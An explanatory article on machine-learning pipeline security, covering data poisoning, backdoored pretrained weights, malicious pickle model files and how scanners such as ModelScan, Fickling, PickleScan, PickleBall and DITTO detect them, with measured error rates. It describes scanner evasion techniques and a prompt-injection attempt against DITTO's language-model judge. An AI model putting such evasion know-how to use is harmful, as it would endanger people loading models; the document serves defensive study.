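# Security tools for machine-learning pipelines (MLSecOps): how they work and what they detect

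## The machine-learning pipeline, its attackers and the kinds of security tool

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of protecting a machine-learning model at every stage, from collecting training data to running the model on servers. The term also covers the tools that companies and volunteers have built for this, such as scanners, signing software, test libraries and monitors.

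A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A spam filter's weights, for instance, reflect a large set of mail that somebody sorted into spam and ordinary messages. An attacker who cannot touch the filter's code may still be able to change its behaviour by changing that mail. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) is partly an advertisement for the field, but it makes a sound point that a compromised model can make millions of wrong decisions while appearing to work normally.

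### One pipeline, step by step

A pipeline is the chain of steps and software that turns data into a trained, deployed model. For example, a mail provider building a spam filter collects messages, trains a model on them and stores the result as a model file. It may publish that file, or download someone else's as a starting point. It then deploys the model on servers and monitors it in use.

Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a whitepaper that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in August 2025, gives the example of an attacker who slips forged messages into a spam filter's training data so that the finished filter lets a certain kind of phishing mail through. Poisoning can also work without forged messages. OpenSSF describes an insider who edits a configuration file so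 that a mix drawn equally from two sources becomes 70 to 30 in favour of the less reliable one. Every example in the new mix has already passed its checks, so a tool that inspects examples one at a time may not detect the change.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two ways for outsiders to tamper with training data. Large datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what it serves. Companies also hire outside services to label their data, and anyone who tampers with the labels changes what the model learns.

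During training, the provider depends on other people's software. OpenSSF gives the example of a data scientist who installs an altered charting package that draws charts as expected but also copies the training data to somewhere outside the organization. MITRE cites a real case from the last week of December 2022, when attackers compromised a package used by the nightly builds of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training models.

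Many teams also start with weights that someone else trained and fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset of their own. Those weights may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the hypothetical example of a face-recognition system that works properly for its legitimate users but also admits anyone wearing a particular pattern. Poisoning, an attack on data, is one way to plant a backdoor in a model, though people often confuse the two. An insider can also plant one by secretly fine-tuning the model, as can anyone who rewrites the automated training code.

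The provider then saves its model, which creates a different kind of risk. MITRE notes that loading a model often means executing code stored in the model file. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in storage format, whose files are small programs that run when loaded. An attacker who can alter such a file can run code on the machine of whoever opens it. The model may still filter spam correctly, because the attacker's target is the machine. Anyone with write access to the file storage can also replace a tested model with another, and read access is enough to copy one.

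A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models, gives strangers those opportunities too. An attacker can upload an altered version of a popular model and wait for people to build on it. OpenSSF mentions that an attacker can also take over a respected publisher's account, so that every pipeline that automatically fetches the latest version downloads the attacker's change. In what MITRE calls a "rug pull", the attacker publishes a harmless package, waits for it to gain users, and then releases a malicious version. Approving one version of a file therefore gives little assurance that the next version is safe.

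Once the filter is in service, an attacker can target its inputs without altering the model. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. MITRE's catalogue includes a case close to the running example, in which researchers at Silent Break Security wanted to get past Proofpoint's email protection. They first built a model that imitated it, then used the imitation to learn how to write malicious messages that the real system scored as acceptable. An attacker may also copy a model simply to have the copy. Repeated queries can also reveal information about the training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of that data from the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether the data included a particular person's record.

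Attackers can make money by fooling a model. MITRE lists a case in which two people in China got past a local tax system's facial recognition by hijacking the camera feed, set up a shell company and collected $77 million on fraudulent invoices.

Some attacks on machine-learning systems involve no machine learning. Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police forces, protected its source code with a password but misconfigured the server so that anyone could register an account. An outside researcher did so and found working credentials and the keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. An attacker with that kind of access can take over the servers, alter the training data or steal the model. A later section covers ordinary vulnerabilities in the software around a model.

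Monitoring, the last step, gives attackers two more openings. Staff watch for drift, a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in its outputs. OpenSSF describes an attacker who sends odd but harmless inputs until staff stop reading the alarms. The second opening is the feedback loop. If the provider retrains its filter on messages that users have marked as safe, those users are supplying training data, and some of them may be spammers. Microsoft had this problem with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. A coordinated group sent it abuse, it began to produce abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

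The attackers in these cases differ mostly in what they can reach. MITRE's categories of model access range from full knowledge of a model's internals to only being present in the physical place where its sensors gather data. Customers who can send queries and strangers who can upload to a hub fall between these extremes. OpenSSF's examples repeatedly include insiders. These differences affect the choice of defence. For example, limiting the number of queries slows a customer who is trying to copy the model but does nothing about an employee who can copy the file.

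### Where the name came from

MLSecOps is the fourth term in a series. The first, DevOps, joined software development to operations, the work of running software, and automated the path between them so that teams could release changes quickly. According to OpenSSF's history, security did not keep up. Teams still checked it only at the end, when flaws were expensive to fix. DevSecOps, a term OpenSSF illustrates with documents from around 2021, moved these checks into the daily work. When a developer submits a change, automatic checks examine the code and the outside packages it uses before anyone merges the change.

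Machine learning got its own version of DevOps, called MLOps, because its products depend on data as well as code. They also get worse as the world changes from what their training data described, so teams retrain them. MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps did to DevOps. The Cloud Security Alliance defines it as protecting the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of data, software and models. Security textbooks have long grouped the first three together. The addition of traceability reflects how hard it is to tell what went into a model from its finished weights.

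OpenSSF acknowledges that the analogy with DevSecOps has limits. Retraining can change a model's behaviour without any change to the code, so last month's security review may no longer describe the model. Defences against many attacks on models work only with some probability, which makes them weak against an adversary who can try many times. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers now do much of the building, and OpenSSF reports that on average they know much less about security than conventional software developers do. That is one reason the field relies so heavily on automated tools.

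### Two ways of arranging the threats

OpenSSF arranges its whitepaper by the builder's calendar. It grew out of a paper that Ericsson, the telecoms company, donated, and it divides the pipeline into nine stages:

1. planning and design
2. data engineering
3. experimentation
4. pipeline development and testing
5. continuous integration, in which changes are merged and tested automatically
6. continuous deployment
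7. continuous training
8. model serving
9. monitoring

OpenSSF maps ten threats onto these stages, taken from a 2023 list by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of common flaws in web applications. Supply-chain attacks, which arrive through somebody else's software, data or model, appear at every one of the nine stages except monitoring. Six of the ten threats appear at model serving, including input manipulation, model theft and both privacy attacks, because that is where strangers can send the model queries. OpenSSF maps all ten to planning, reasoning that protections left out of the plan are unlikely to be added later.

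OpenSSF then lists protective measures and free tools for each stage. For data engineering it lists Great Expectations and Deequ, which test datasets against rules; for continuous integration, ModelScan, which inspects model files; and for model serving, garak, which probes language models for weaknesses. OpenSSF presents these as examples and doesn't claim they are the best available. The grid matches tools to stages by purpose and doesn't measure how well they work. The foundation's own projects feature prominently. SLSA, its scheme for recording how software was built, has a tick at all nine stages. The whitepaper is chiefly about classic machine learning, the fraud detectors and recommendation systems that most companies were running before chatbots arrived, but its lists include a few tools for language models.

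MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. ATLAS dates from 2020 and borrows its design from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A "tactic" is an aim, such as getting in or stealing data, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, which suggests that much of an attack on an AI system is ordinary intrusion. The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining the ability to query or inspect the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training an imitation model or poisoning the target. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this staging offline, on their own computers, where defenders' tools can't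 detect it.

In OpenSSF's grid, a downloaded model with a backdoor in its weights is a transfer-learning attack and belongs to the experimentation stage, when a data scientist picks a model to start from. In ATLAS, it is a compromise of the AI supply chain, one of the ways an adversary gains initial access. The grid is more convenient for a team deciding which checks to install, while ATLAS is more useful to an investigator who has found the bad model and wants to know what the intruder did next.

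The catalogue has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project, which included banks, Microsoft and several security vendors, has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies since 2024. MITRE now issues a release every month. Much of the growth concerns AI agents, systems in which a language model calls other programs and acts on the results. The additions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and extracting data through the tools that an agent is allowed to use. The May 2026 release held about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the security-training company CyberDefenders.

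The case studies are real, as the glossary entry says, but MITRE labels each one as either an incident or an exercise. Six of the first nine in the catalogue are exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to show that they could. MITRE also labels techniques by maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or, if attackers have used them in earnest, Realized. Within the supply chain, it rates tampering with hardware as Feasible, tampering with a registry of containers (packaged software ready to run) as Demonstrated, and tampering with data, AI software or models as Realized. For a team with a limited budget, that ordering is probably more useful than the total.

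ATLAS also lists mitigations. MITRE tags each one with the phases of a model's life to which it applies and with whether it involves policy, ordinary cybersecurity or AI specifically. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry on AI red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission, and gave it every one of these tags. Ten days later it added a limit on the computing resources one request may use, which applies only to the deployment and maintenance phases.

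### The kinds of tool

For choosing between tools, it is more practical to sort them by what they examine, which neither scheme does. The table sorts them this way, with examples mostly from OpenSSF's lists.

| Kind of tool | What it reads | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-file scanner | The contents of a model file, usually without loading it | Would opening this file run harmful code? | ModelScan |
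| Signing and provenance tool | A file's digital fingerprint, its signature, records of how the model was made | Is this the file its publisher released, and where did it come from? | Sigstore, SLSA, GUAC |
| Training-data check | Datasets, labels, records of earlier versions | Are any examples malformed, mislabelled or planted? | Great Expectations, Deequ, DVC |
| Backdoor detector | Trained weights, or the model's reactions to test inputs | Does a trigger set off hidden behaviour? | Mostly research code |
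| Adversarial-testing library | A model's outputs on altered inputs, sometimes its weights too | How small a change to the input produces a wrong answer? | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox, TextAttack |
| Language-model vulnerability scanner | Replies to a stock of hostile prompts | Which known kinds of attack get through? | garak |
| Monitor | Statistics on live inputs and outputs | Has the data or the model's behaviour changed? | Evidently, whylogs |
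| Input and output filter | Each request and reply as it passes | Should this one go through? | LLM Guard |
| Scanner for the pipeline's own software | Source code, notebooks, containers, lists of packages | Does the software around the model have known flaws? | Dependency-Check, Grype, Bandit, NB Defense |

Provenance, in the second row, means a verifiable record of where a model or dataset came from and how it was made.

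A good answer in one row does not guarantee a good answer in another. A model file may contain no harmful code and still hold weights with a backdoor. A valid signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, which is little help if the publisher trained on poisoned data, and OpenSSF notes that signatures protect only those who check them. Some rows also have more tools than others. OpenSSF names several tools for testing data and several for ordinary software flaws, but none whose main job is to search finished weights for backdoors.

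### Who makes the tools

Much of this software is free. Some comes from foundations. Sigstore, SLSA and GUAC are OpenSSF projects, and OWASP maintains Dependency-Check. Nvidia publishes garak, Amazon publishes Deequ, and university research groups developed Foolbox and TextAttack. Model hubs also scan the files they host. Hugging Face, for instance, shows the scan results beside the files its users upload.

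Start-ups make the rest, and established security companies have been buying them. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses and sold filters for models in use. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks, a large vendor of firewalls and other network security, bought Protect AI, which made three of the free tools in the table: ModelScan, LLM Guard and NB Defense. A free scanner and a commercial one may therefore have the same owner, so it helps to know who ran any test that ranks them.

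### Error rates, and what "threats covered" leaves out

Three figures describe how well a detection tool works. In an invented example, a scanner receives 1,000 model files, 975 harmless and 25 harmful. It crashes on some files and cannot read the format of others, so it gives a verdict on only 900. Scanning coverage is the share of files for which a scanner finishes its analysis and gives a verdict, which is 90 per cent here.

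Suppose the 900 are 880 harmless files and 20 harmful ones. The scanner flags 44 of the harmless files and passes 4 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a tool flags, is 44 out of 880, or 5 per cent. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful items that a tool passes as harmless, is 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent, counting only files that received a verdict.

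With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, 44 of the scanner's 60 alarms are false, so if someone investigates every alarm, nearly three-quarters of the investigations will be wasted. This happens because harmful files are rare, and the rarer they are, the larger the proportion of false alarms. The scanner also gave no verdict on five of the 25 harmful files. If the pipeline loads whatever the scanner fails to read, those five get in along with the four it missed, which is 36 per cent of the harmful files. The tool's maker could truthfully report missing 20 per cent by counting only the harmful files that got a verdict.

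A vendor may instead advertise the number of threats its product covers, perhaps as a copy of the ATLAS matrix with most of the boxes coloured in. This number counts the kinds of attack for which the product has some check. It doesn't measure how many attacks of each kind the check would catch, and it can't measure false alarms because the count doesn't involve harmless files.

ATLAS entries are broad. For example, a single entry for supply-chain attacks that arrive through a model covers both ordinary malware in a model file and adversarial techniques applied to the model itself. A vendor could arguably claim to cover that entry with a scanner that recognises only one well-known piece of malware and cannot examine weights. Measuring the scanner's detection rate requires running it on harmful and harmless files that the vendor has not seen, with the right answer known for each, and counting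 the results across all of them.

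## How scanners inspect pickle model files

Most model-file scanners focus on pickle files and look for harmful code in different ways. Some also reject harmless models, because harmless models use the same pickle features as harmful ones.

### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model in memory is a collection of Python objects. Most of it is tensors, which are large arrays of weights, but it also includes settings and sometimes objects that describe the model's structure. Serialisation writes these objects to a file, and deserialisation rebuilds them from it. Pickle can serialise almost any Python object, and PyTorch uses it by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the usual result as a ZIP archive, with the weights in separate entries and the instructions for rebuilding the objects in a pickle file called data.pkl.

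Those instructions are a sequence of small operations, which Python runs on a stack machine, a simple interpreter that keeps its working values in a pile. Each operation puts a value on top of the pile, takes values off it or changes a value already there. When the machine reaches the STOP operation, it returns the top value to the program that opened the file.

Most operations only create simple values such as numbers, text and lists. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the sensitive ones into three groups:

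- Import operations fetch a function or class from a Python library on the user's machine. GLOBAL, for instance, reads the name of a library and the name of a function from the file.
- Invocation operations call something. REDUCE applies a function to its arguments, and NEWOBJ creates an object of a given class.
- Alteration operations, such as SETITEM and APPEND, change an existing object. The object need not belong to the model, because a file can import something that the running program already uses and change it there.

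Harmless models also need pickle's operations for importing and calling functions. A Python class can specify a function that rebuilds its objects. Saving an object writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and loading the file calls the function with those arguments. PyTorch uses several such functions to rebuild tensors.

A pickle file can refer to functions by name but cannot define new ones, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. This gives little protection, because a pickle file can contain text, and Python's built-in exec function runs any text it receives as a program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this danger back to 2011.

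### A file that calls print

The smallest useful example has five operations. It calls print, the Python function that displays text on the screen.

| Operation | What the machine does | The pile afterwards, top value last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads the names "builtins" and "print" from the file and imports the print function | print |
| BINUNICODE | Reads the text "hello" from the file | print, "hello" |
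| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a one-item list of arguments | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes off the arguments, calls print with them and leaves the result in its place | None |
| STOP | Hands the top value to the program and finishes | empty |

The fourth operation prints "hello" on the screen before the program that opened the file has received anything. The program then receives None, Python's value for "nothing", because print doesn't return a result. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would add the call to a real model's file, so that the model still loaded. Hugging Face's documentation includes a similar demonstration, in which a file displays a taunt and then delivers the expected data.

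A file that deletes the user's documents could have the same five operations, with a different function and different text. A file that rebuilds a tensor also imports and calls a function. A scanner therefore cannot tell safe files from harmful ones by the operations alone. It has to check which function the file imports and, ideally, what the file does with it.

### How common pickle still is

The surest protection is to avoid pickle. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF, covered in a later section, restrict a file to data in a fixed layout. Many publishers still use pickle, though two surveys of Hugging Face differ widely on how many.

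Kellas and colleagues studied repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 such repositories contained at least one pickle model. Many of those also offered a Safetensors copy, but repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads.

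The two estimates of pickle's share, 44.9 per cent and then 9.3 per cent little more than a year later, are not directly comparable because their samples and methods differ. The 2025 sample includes old models that people still download, while the later one leaves out everything created before July 2025. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by extension. Qin and colleagues started from extensions but checked the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, which ruled out 580 of their 10,125 candidates. The most likely explanation is that most new publishers have moved to other formats while a large stock of old pickle files remains in use.

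People still publish many new pickle files. The 929 repositories held 9,544 of them, from publishers including OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that some people had fine-tuned models originally released as Safetensors, such as Llama 4, and published the result with an extra pickle file containing their training settings.

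### Checking names against a list

The three best-known free scanners, ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan, mainly check the names of the functions that a file imports.

Protect AI's *ModelScan* uses a denylist, which means it flags what is on the list and permits everything else. Protect AI says the tool reads a file byte by byte, without loading it, and looks for signatures of unsafe code. It ranks each finding from low to critical. In the print file, it would find the names "builtins" and "print" and compare them with its list. There is little reason to list print, since it only displays text, and if it isn't listed, ModelScan reports no problem.

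ModelScan passes functions that aren't on its denylist, which is reasonable for print but also lets through harmful functions its developers didn't think of. A complete denylist would have to include every dangerous function in virtually every Python library, which the security company Trail of Bits considers impossible in practice. Kellas and colleagues examined the malicious models that ModelScan had passed and found that some used functions missing from the list. Others loaded their harmful part from elsewhere once they were running, so it wasn't in the file ModelScan inspected.

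Qin and colleagues measured an average ModelScan scan time of 0.16 seconds per file on a MacBook. Protect AI recommends running ModelScan at three points in a pipeline: before anyone loads a downloaded model, after training, and before deployment. ModelScan reports the result through its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The code is 1 if ModelScan finds something unsafe, 2 if the scan fails and 3 if it supports none of the files, so a pipeline that stops only for a 1 lets unscanned files through.

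Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, permits only the imports on an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) sets out four conditions for permitting an import. The import must not be able to run code in any form, read or change an object's attributes or items, obtain other Python objects, or start another round of deserialisation. The company's engineers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless imports to the list. A short list was enough for most popular models because they tend to use the same few functions.

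Once a developer enables it with a line of code, Fickling checks each import while Python loads the file and stops with an error at the first one that isn't on the list. It would almost certainly stop the example at GLOBAL. Although print may well meet the four conditions, the list comes from functions that real models import, and models don't need print. Fickling would also stop a harmful function that nobody at Trail of Bits had heard of, which is its main advantage over a denylist. To get through, an attacker would have to do the damage using only permitted functions, or find one that the reviewers had wrongly judged safe.

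An allowlist can raise false alarms on harmless models that import something unusual. Trail of Bits reported very few false alarms in its own test, while Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model. The two teams may have tested different checks, since Fickling's page on PyPI, Python's public package index, describes a general safety check as well as the machine-learning allowlist. Qin and colleagues mention only a few built-in names, such as set and bool, when describing Fickling's default list, which doesn't sound like a list drawn from 3,000 model files.

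For closer analysis, Fickling can also translate a pickle file into ordinary Python code without running it. It would turn the print example into a few lines that import print and call it with "hello". An analyst could quickly see that this is harmless, but the translation of a large model is much longer. Qin and colleagues found that the routine code for reconstructing the model could make the important part hard to find. In their timing test, Fickling took 0.25 seconds per file.

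PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist of functions known to be safe with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. A function on neither list is unknown, and the user has to decide what to do about it. Hugging Face extracts a file's imports by reading the operations in order without executing them, then lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious.

PickleScan can alert users to a harmful function that its developers did not foresee, but this only helps if users take the warning seriously. A scan takes 0.21 seconds per file, so the main burden is the attention people must give to the warnings. Of the 8,859 recent pickle files for which Qin and colleagues had Hugging Face's verdict, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". About a third of the files therefore had no clear verdict.

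Scanner reports give users little help in deciding whether a flagged model is safe. The sample report on PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, names a dangerous function in a demonstration model but doesn't show how the model uses it. Kellas and colleagues investigated one such warning about an English-language model with more than a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that had produced it, which few users will do for every download.

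All three scanners also depend on finding the operations that Python will run. A model file is often an archive, and PyTorch and similar libraries can open some kinds of archive that the scanners cannot. Damaged files cause a related problem. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, who found that PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs each operation as it reads it, without checking the whole file first, so if a file is damaged near the end, the earlier operations still run.

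A scanner must also be able to see the function's name. Pickle has a few import operations that give a number instead of a name, and Python looks the number up in a table. The file can change that table while it loads, so a scanner that reads names without tracking those changes may not discover which function the file will import.

### Recording what happens as the file loads

ModelTracer, a research tool by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, avoids the problem of hidden names by loading the file and recording what it does. According to Kellas and colleagues, it raises an alarm if loading the file triggers any of four system calls (requests to the operating system): execve, which starts another program; socket and connect, which programs use for network connections; and chmod, which changes a file's permissions.

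ModelTracer would raise no alarm when the print file displays its greeting, because displaying text uses none of the four calls. It can detect code however an attacker has packaged or disguised it, provided that the code runs during the trace and uses one of those calls. But ModelTracer doesn't treat reading and writing files as suspicious, so it misses a model that steals or overwrites a document without making any of those calls. It could also miss code that waits until someone uses the model, or that runs only on certain machines.

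This method runs the attacker's code, so it is safe only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from any systems or data the code could harm. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they judged it unsafe to run on an ordinary machine. A trace also takes at least as long as loading the model, and the sandbox has to be set up beforehand and cleared afterwards.

### Restricted loaders

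A restricted loader replaces Python's normal unpickler and blocks any operation outside an allowlist while it opens a model file. Fickling's machine-learning mode works much like this. The most widely available example is PyTorch's weights-only loader, introduced in version 1.13 and the default since version 2.6.

When PyTorch's weights-only loader (*_weights_only_unpickler.py*) reaches the GLOBAL instruction in the print file, it joins the two names into "builtins.print" and looks for that entry in a table of permitted functions and classes. The table contains tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few basic Python types such as set. Print is not in the table, so the loader stops with an error without importing or running it.

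If the file had got past that point, the loader would have checked the function again at REDUCE, before calling it. The loader also limits alterations. For example, APPEND can add items only to an ordinary list. It rejects any operation it does not handle. Users can add functions to the table, but the loader blocks everything from four modules that deal with the operating system and Python's internals, even if the user has approved it.

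An attacker would need to cause harm using only what is in the table. Qin and colleagues know of no exploit that does this with PyTorch's default list, although researchers have built such attacks against allowlists in other software. PyTorch's developers warn that a file can still crash the program or exhaust the machine's resources (denial of service), and may still be able to corrupt memory.

Allowing only listed functions also stops some harmless models from loading. Kellas and colleagues sampled popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of the 1,426 they could check, or 15.4 per cent, at least one model needed a function outside the default list. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

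When the loader refuses a model, the error message lists two ways to continue, approving the function or switching the protection off, with a warning to do either only if the user trusts the source. Some libraries already switch the protection off for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, disables the weights-only loader because its own models cannot load with it. This seems to me a serious weakness in practice, because a strict default protects users only if it stays on.

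Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to refuse fewer models by writing a separate allowlist for each library. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall analyses the library's source code, starting from the class that defines the model. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits files to import and call that function. Otherwise it permits the class itself. It repeats this for every type of object that the class can contain, and for the types inside those, until it finds no new ones.

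The resulting policy has a list of things a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, it permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls.

Unlike PyTorch's loader, PickleBall keeps loading the print file when GLOBAL requests print, which no model class should need. It puts a harmless stand-in on the stack and raises an error when the file tries to call the stand-in at REDUCE. A file that imported print but never used it would load normally. PickleBall is deliberately lenient because models often carry leftover training details that aren't needed to run them, and the source code analysis may have missed the functions involved.

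An attack would again have to use only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but don't rule one out. The policy also has to be accurate, which is difficult in Python because a program can attach new kinds of data to an object at any time. For five of the 16 libraries they tested, the researchers had to edit the source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it properly.

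Writing a policy took a median of 14 seconds and is necessary only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75 per cent, to each load. That comparison used the pickle machine written in Python, and the slowdown may be larger for programs that normally use the faster version written in C.

PickleBall refused 51 of 252 harmless models, while the weights-only loader refused 95. Thirty-six of the 51 belonged to one family of image-recognition models, Ultralytics' YOLOv11. Many of the YOLO failures occurred because a file used a shortened name for something the policy listed under its full name.

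### Emulating the file and judging the context

A scanner that only checks function names against a list can't distinguish good uses of a function from bad ones, so it has to allow the function in every file or in none. One example is getattr, which fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models use it to retrieve one of their own methods while loading, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous.

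Two research designs from 2026 examine more than the names of a file's imports. *SafePickle* proposes a machine-learning classifier that uses deeper features of the file. DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, determines what the file would do and uses a language model to assess whether that behavior is normal for a model file.

DITTO first lets the library the model is meant for, such as PyTorch, open the file as usual, which avoids the problem of archives that a scanner cannot unpack. Just before the pickle operations would run, DITTO diverts them to its own emulator of the pickle machine. The emulator carries out routine operations but only records what sensitive ones would have done.

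With the print file, DITTO would find that print is not on its allowlist, which it takes from PyTorch. It would record the import under a label without fetching the function. At REDUCE, it would add a second entry recording a call to the labelled function with the argument "hello", and nothing would appear on the screen. Because print is not on the allowlist, the import would need further examination before the file could be judged malicious.

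DITTO then shortens the record by working backwards from each suspicious entry, keeping only the suspicious entries and the earlier ones they depend on. For a real malicious model that called eval, a Python function that evaluates text as code, this reduced 258 entries to two. Across the test files, the average fell from 2,995 entries to 404. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, receives the remaining entries, describes how the file uses each suspicious function, and classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious.

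DITTO's instructions to its language model define any action other than loading a model's structure and weights as malicious, so DITTO should flag the print file even though it does no harm. But the result depends on which language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO failed to flag several demonstration attacks that only display a message.

DITTO can catch a malicious file only if the user has chosen a language model that correctly distinguishes malicious files from safe ones, and if DITTO opens the file with the same library function that the user will later use. DITTO chooses the function based on the file extension unless the user specifies one, so an unusual extension can lead to the wrong choice. An attacker might also include text in the file that tells the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but the researchers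 accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file on average, roughly 17 to 26 times as long as the three list-based scanners. The language model accounted for about 96 per cent of that time. By default, DITTO also sends the shortened record to an outside company's servers, which may rule it out for a confidential model.

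## How often pickle scanners are right

Two research teams have tested several of these tools on pickle files they had already sorted into harmless and malicious. Each team had built one of the tools it tested. The second team reused the first team's files, so the two tests are not fully independent.

### The PickleBall test

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. To find the harmless models, they reviewed 400 popular pickle models, picked out 16 libraries that define their own kinds of model, and collected models made with those libraries that had at least 100 downloads a month. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past existing scanners.

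A restricted loader does not label models as safe or malicious, so the researchers counted a harmless model that failed to load as a false positive and a malicious model that loaded as a false negative.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | False negative rate | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 10.7% | 16 | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 47.6% | 0 | 0% |
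| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0 | 0% | 95 | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | 0 | 0% | 51 | 20.2% |

According to the paper's text, ModelScan raised no false alarms, but the paper's table lists 16. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures add up to 252 harmless models and the DITTO test, described below, also suggests 16 false alarms.

ModelTracer never flagged a harmless model, but it missed nearly half of the malicious ones, partly because it ignores file reads and writes.

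Neither restricted loader let a malicious model through, but many harmless models also failed to load. How many depends heavily on which libraries are in the sample. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader blocked came from four of the 16 libraries: Flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. A team that uses none of those four would probably have far fewer than 37.7 per cent of its models blocked.

PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 models. It also stopped two speech models from the MeloTTS library that PyTorch's loader had accepted, because they open a second pickle file once running.

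The miss rates are probably too low. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 were in the collection because a scanner had already found them, so the collection provides little evidence about malware that no scanner has yet caught.

### The DITTO test

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO against the three list-based scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. Of these models, 336 came from Kellas and colleagues' collection, including 83 of the malicious ones. Qin and colleagues reclassified one model from that collection as harmless after inspecting it and running it in a sandbox, so the labels in such a test can be wrong.

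| Scanner | Scanning coverage | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious files that it flags. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a scanner needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. ModelScan's recall was good, but only about two-thirds of its alarms were correct.

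The error rates and F1 leave out every file that a scanner could not read. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious files it read. Its miss rate was 8.4 per cent, so it must have read 83 of the 92 malicious files and flagged about 76. The other 16, or 17 per cent of the 92, would have reached a user whose pipeline loads files that the scanner cannot read. Counting the nine unread files as misses would lower ModelScan's F1 to about 0.74.

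PickleScan's miss rate of zero also needs correcting, because it counts only files the scanner could read. Seven of the malicious files came from other researchers, who had packaged them to hide the pickle data inside from scanners. The three list-based scanners could not read any of these files, so the files lowered the scanners' coverage but did not affect their miss rates.

PickleScan also did well partly because Qin and colleagues credited it with detecting two attacks that it had flagged only because they contained an unknown import. Users who ignore such warnings would miss those attacks, but investigating all of them would waste a lot of time, since only about a quarter of PickleScan's alarms were correct.

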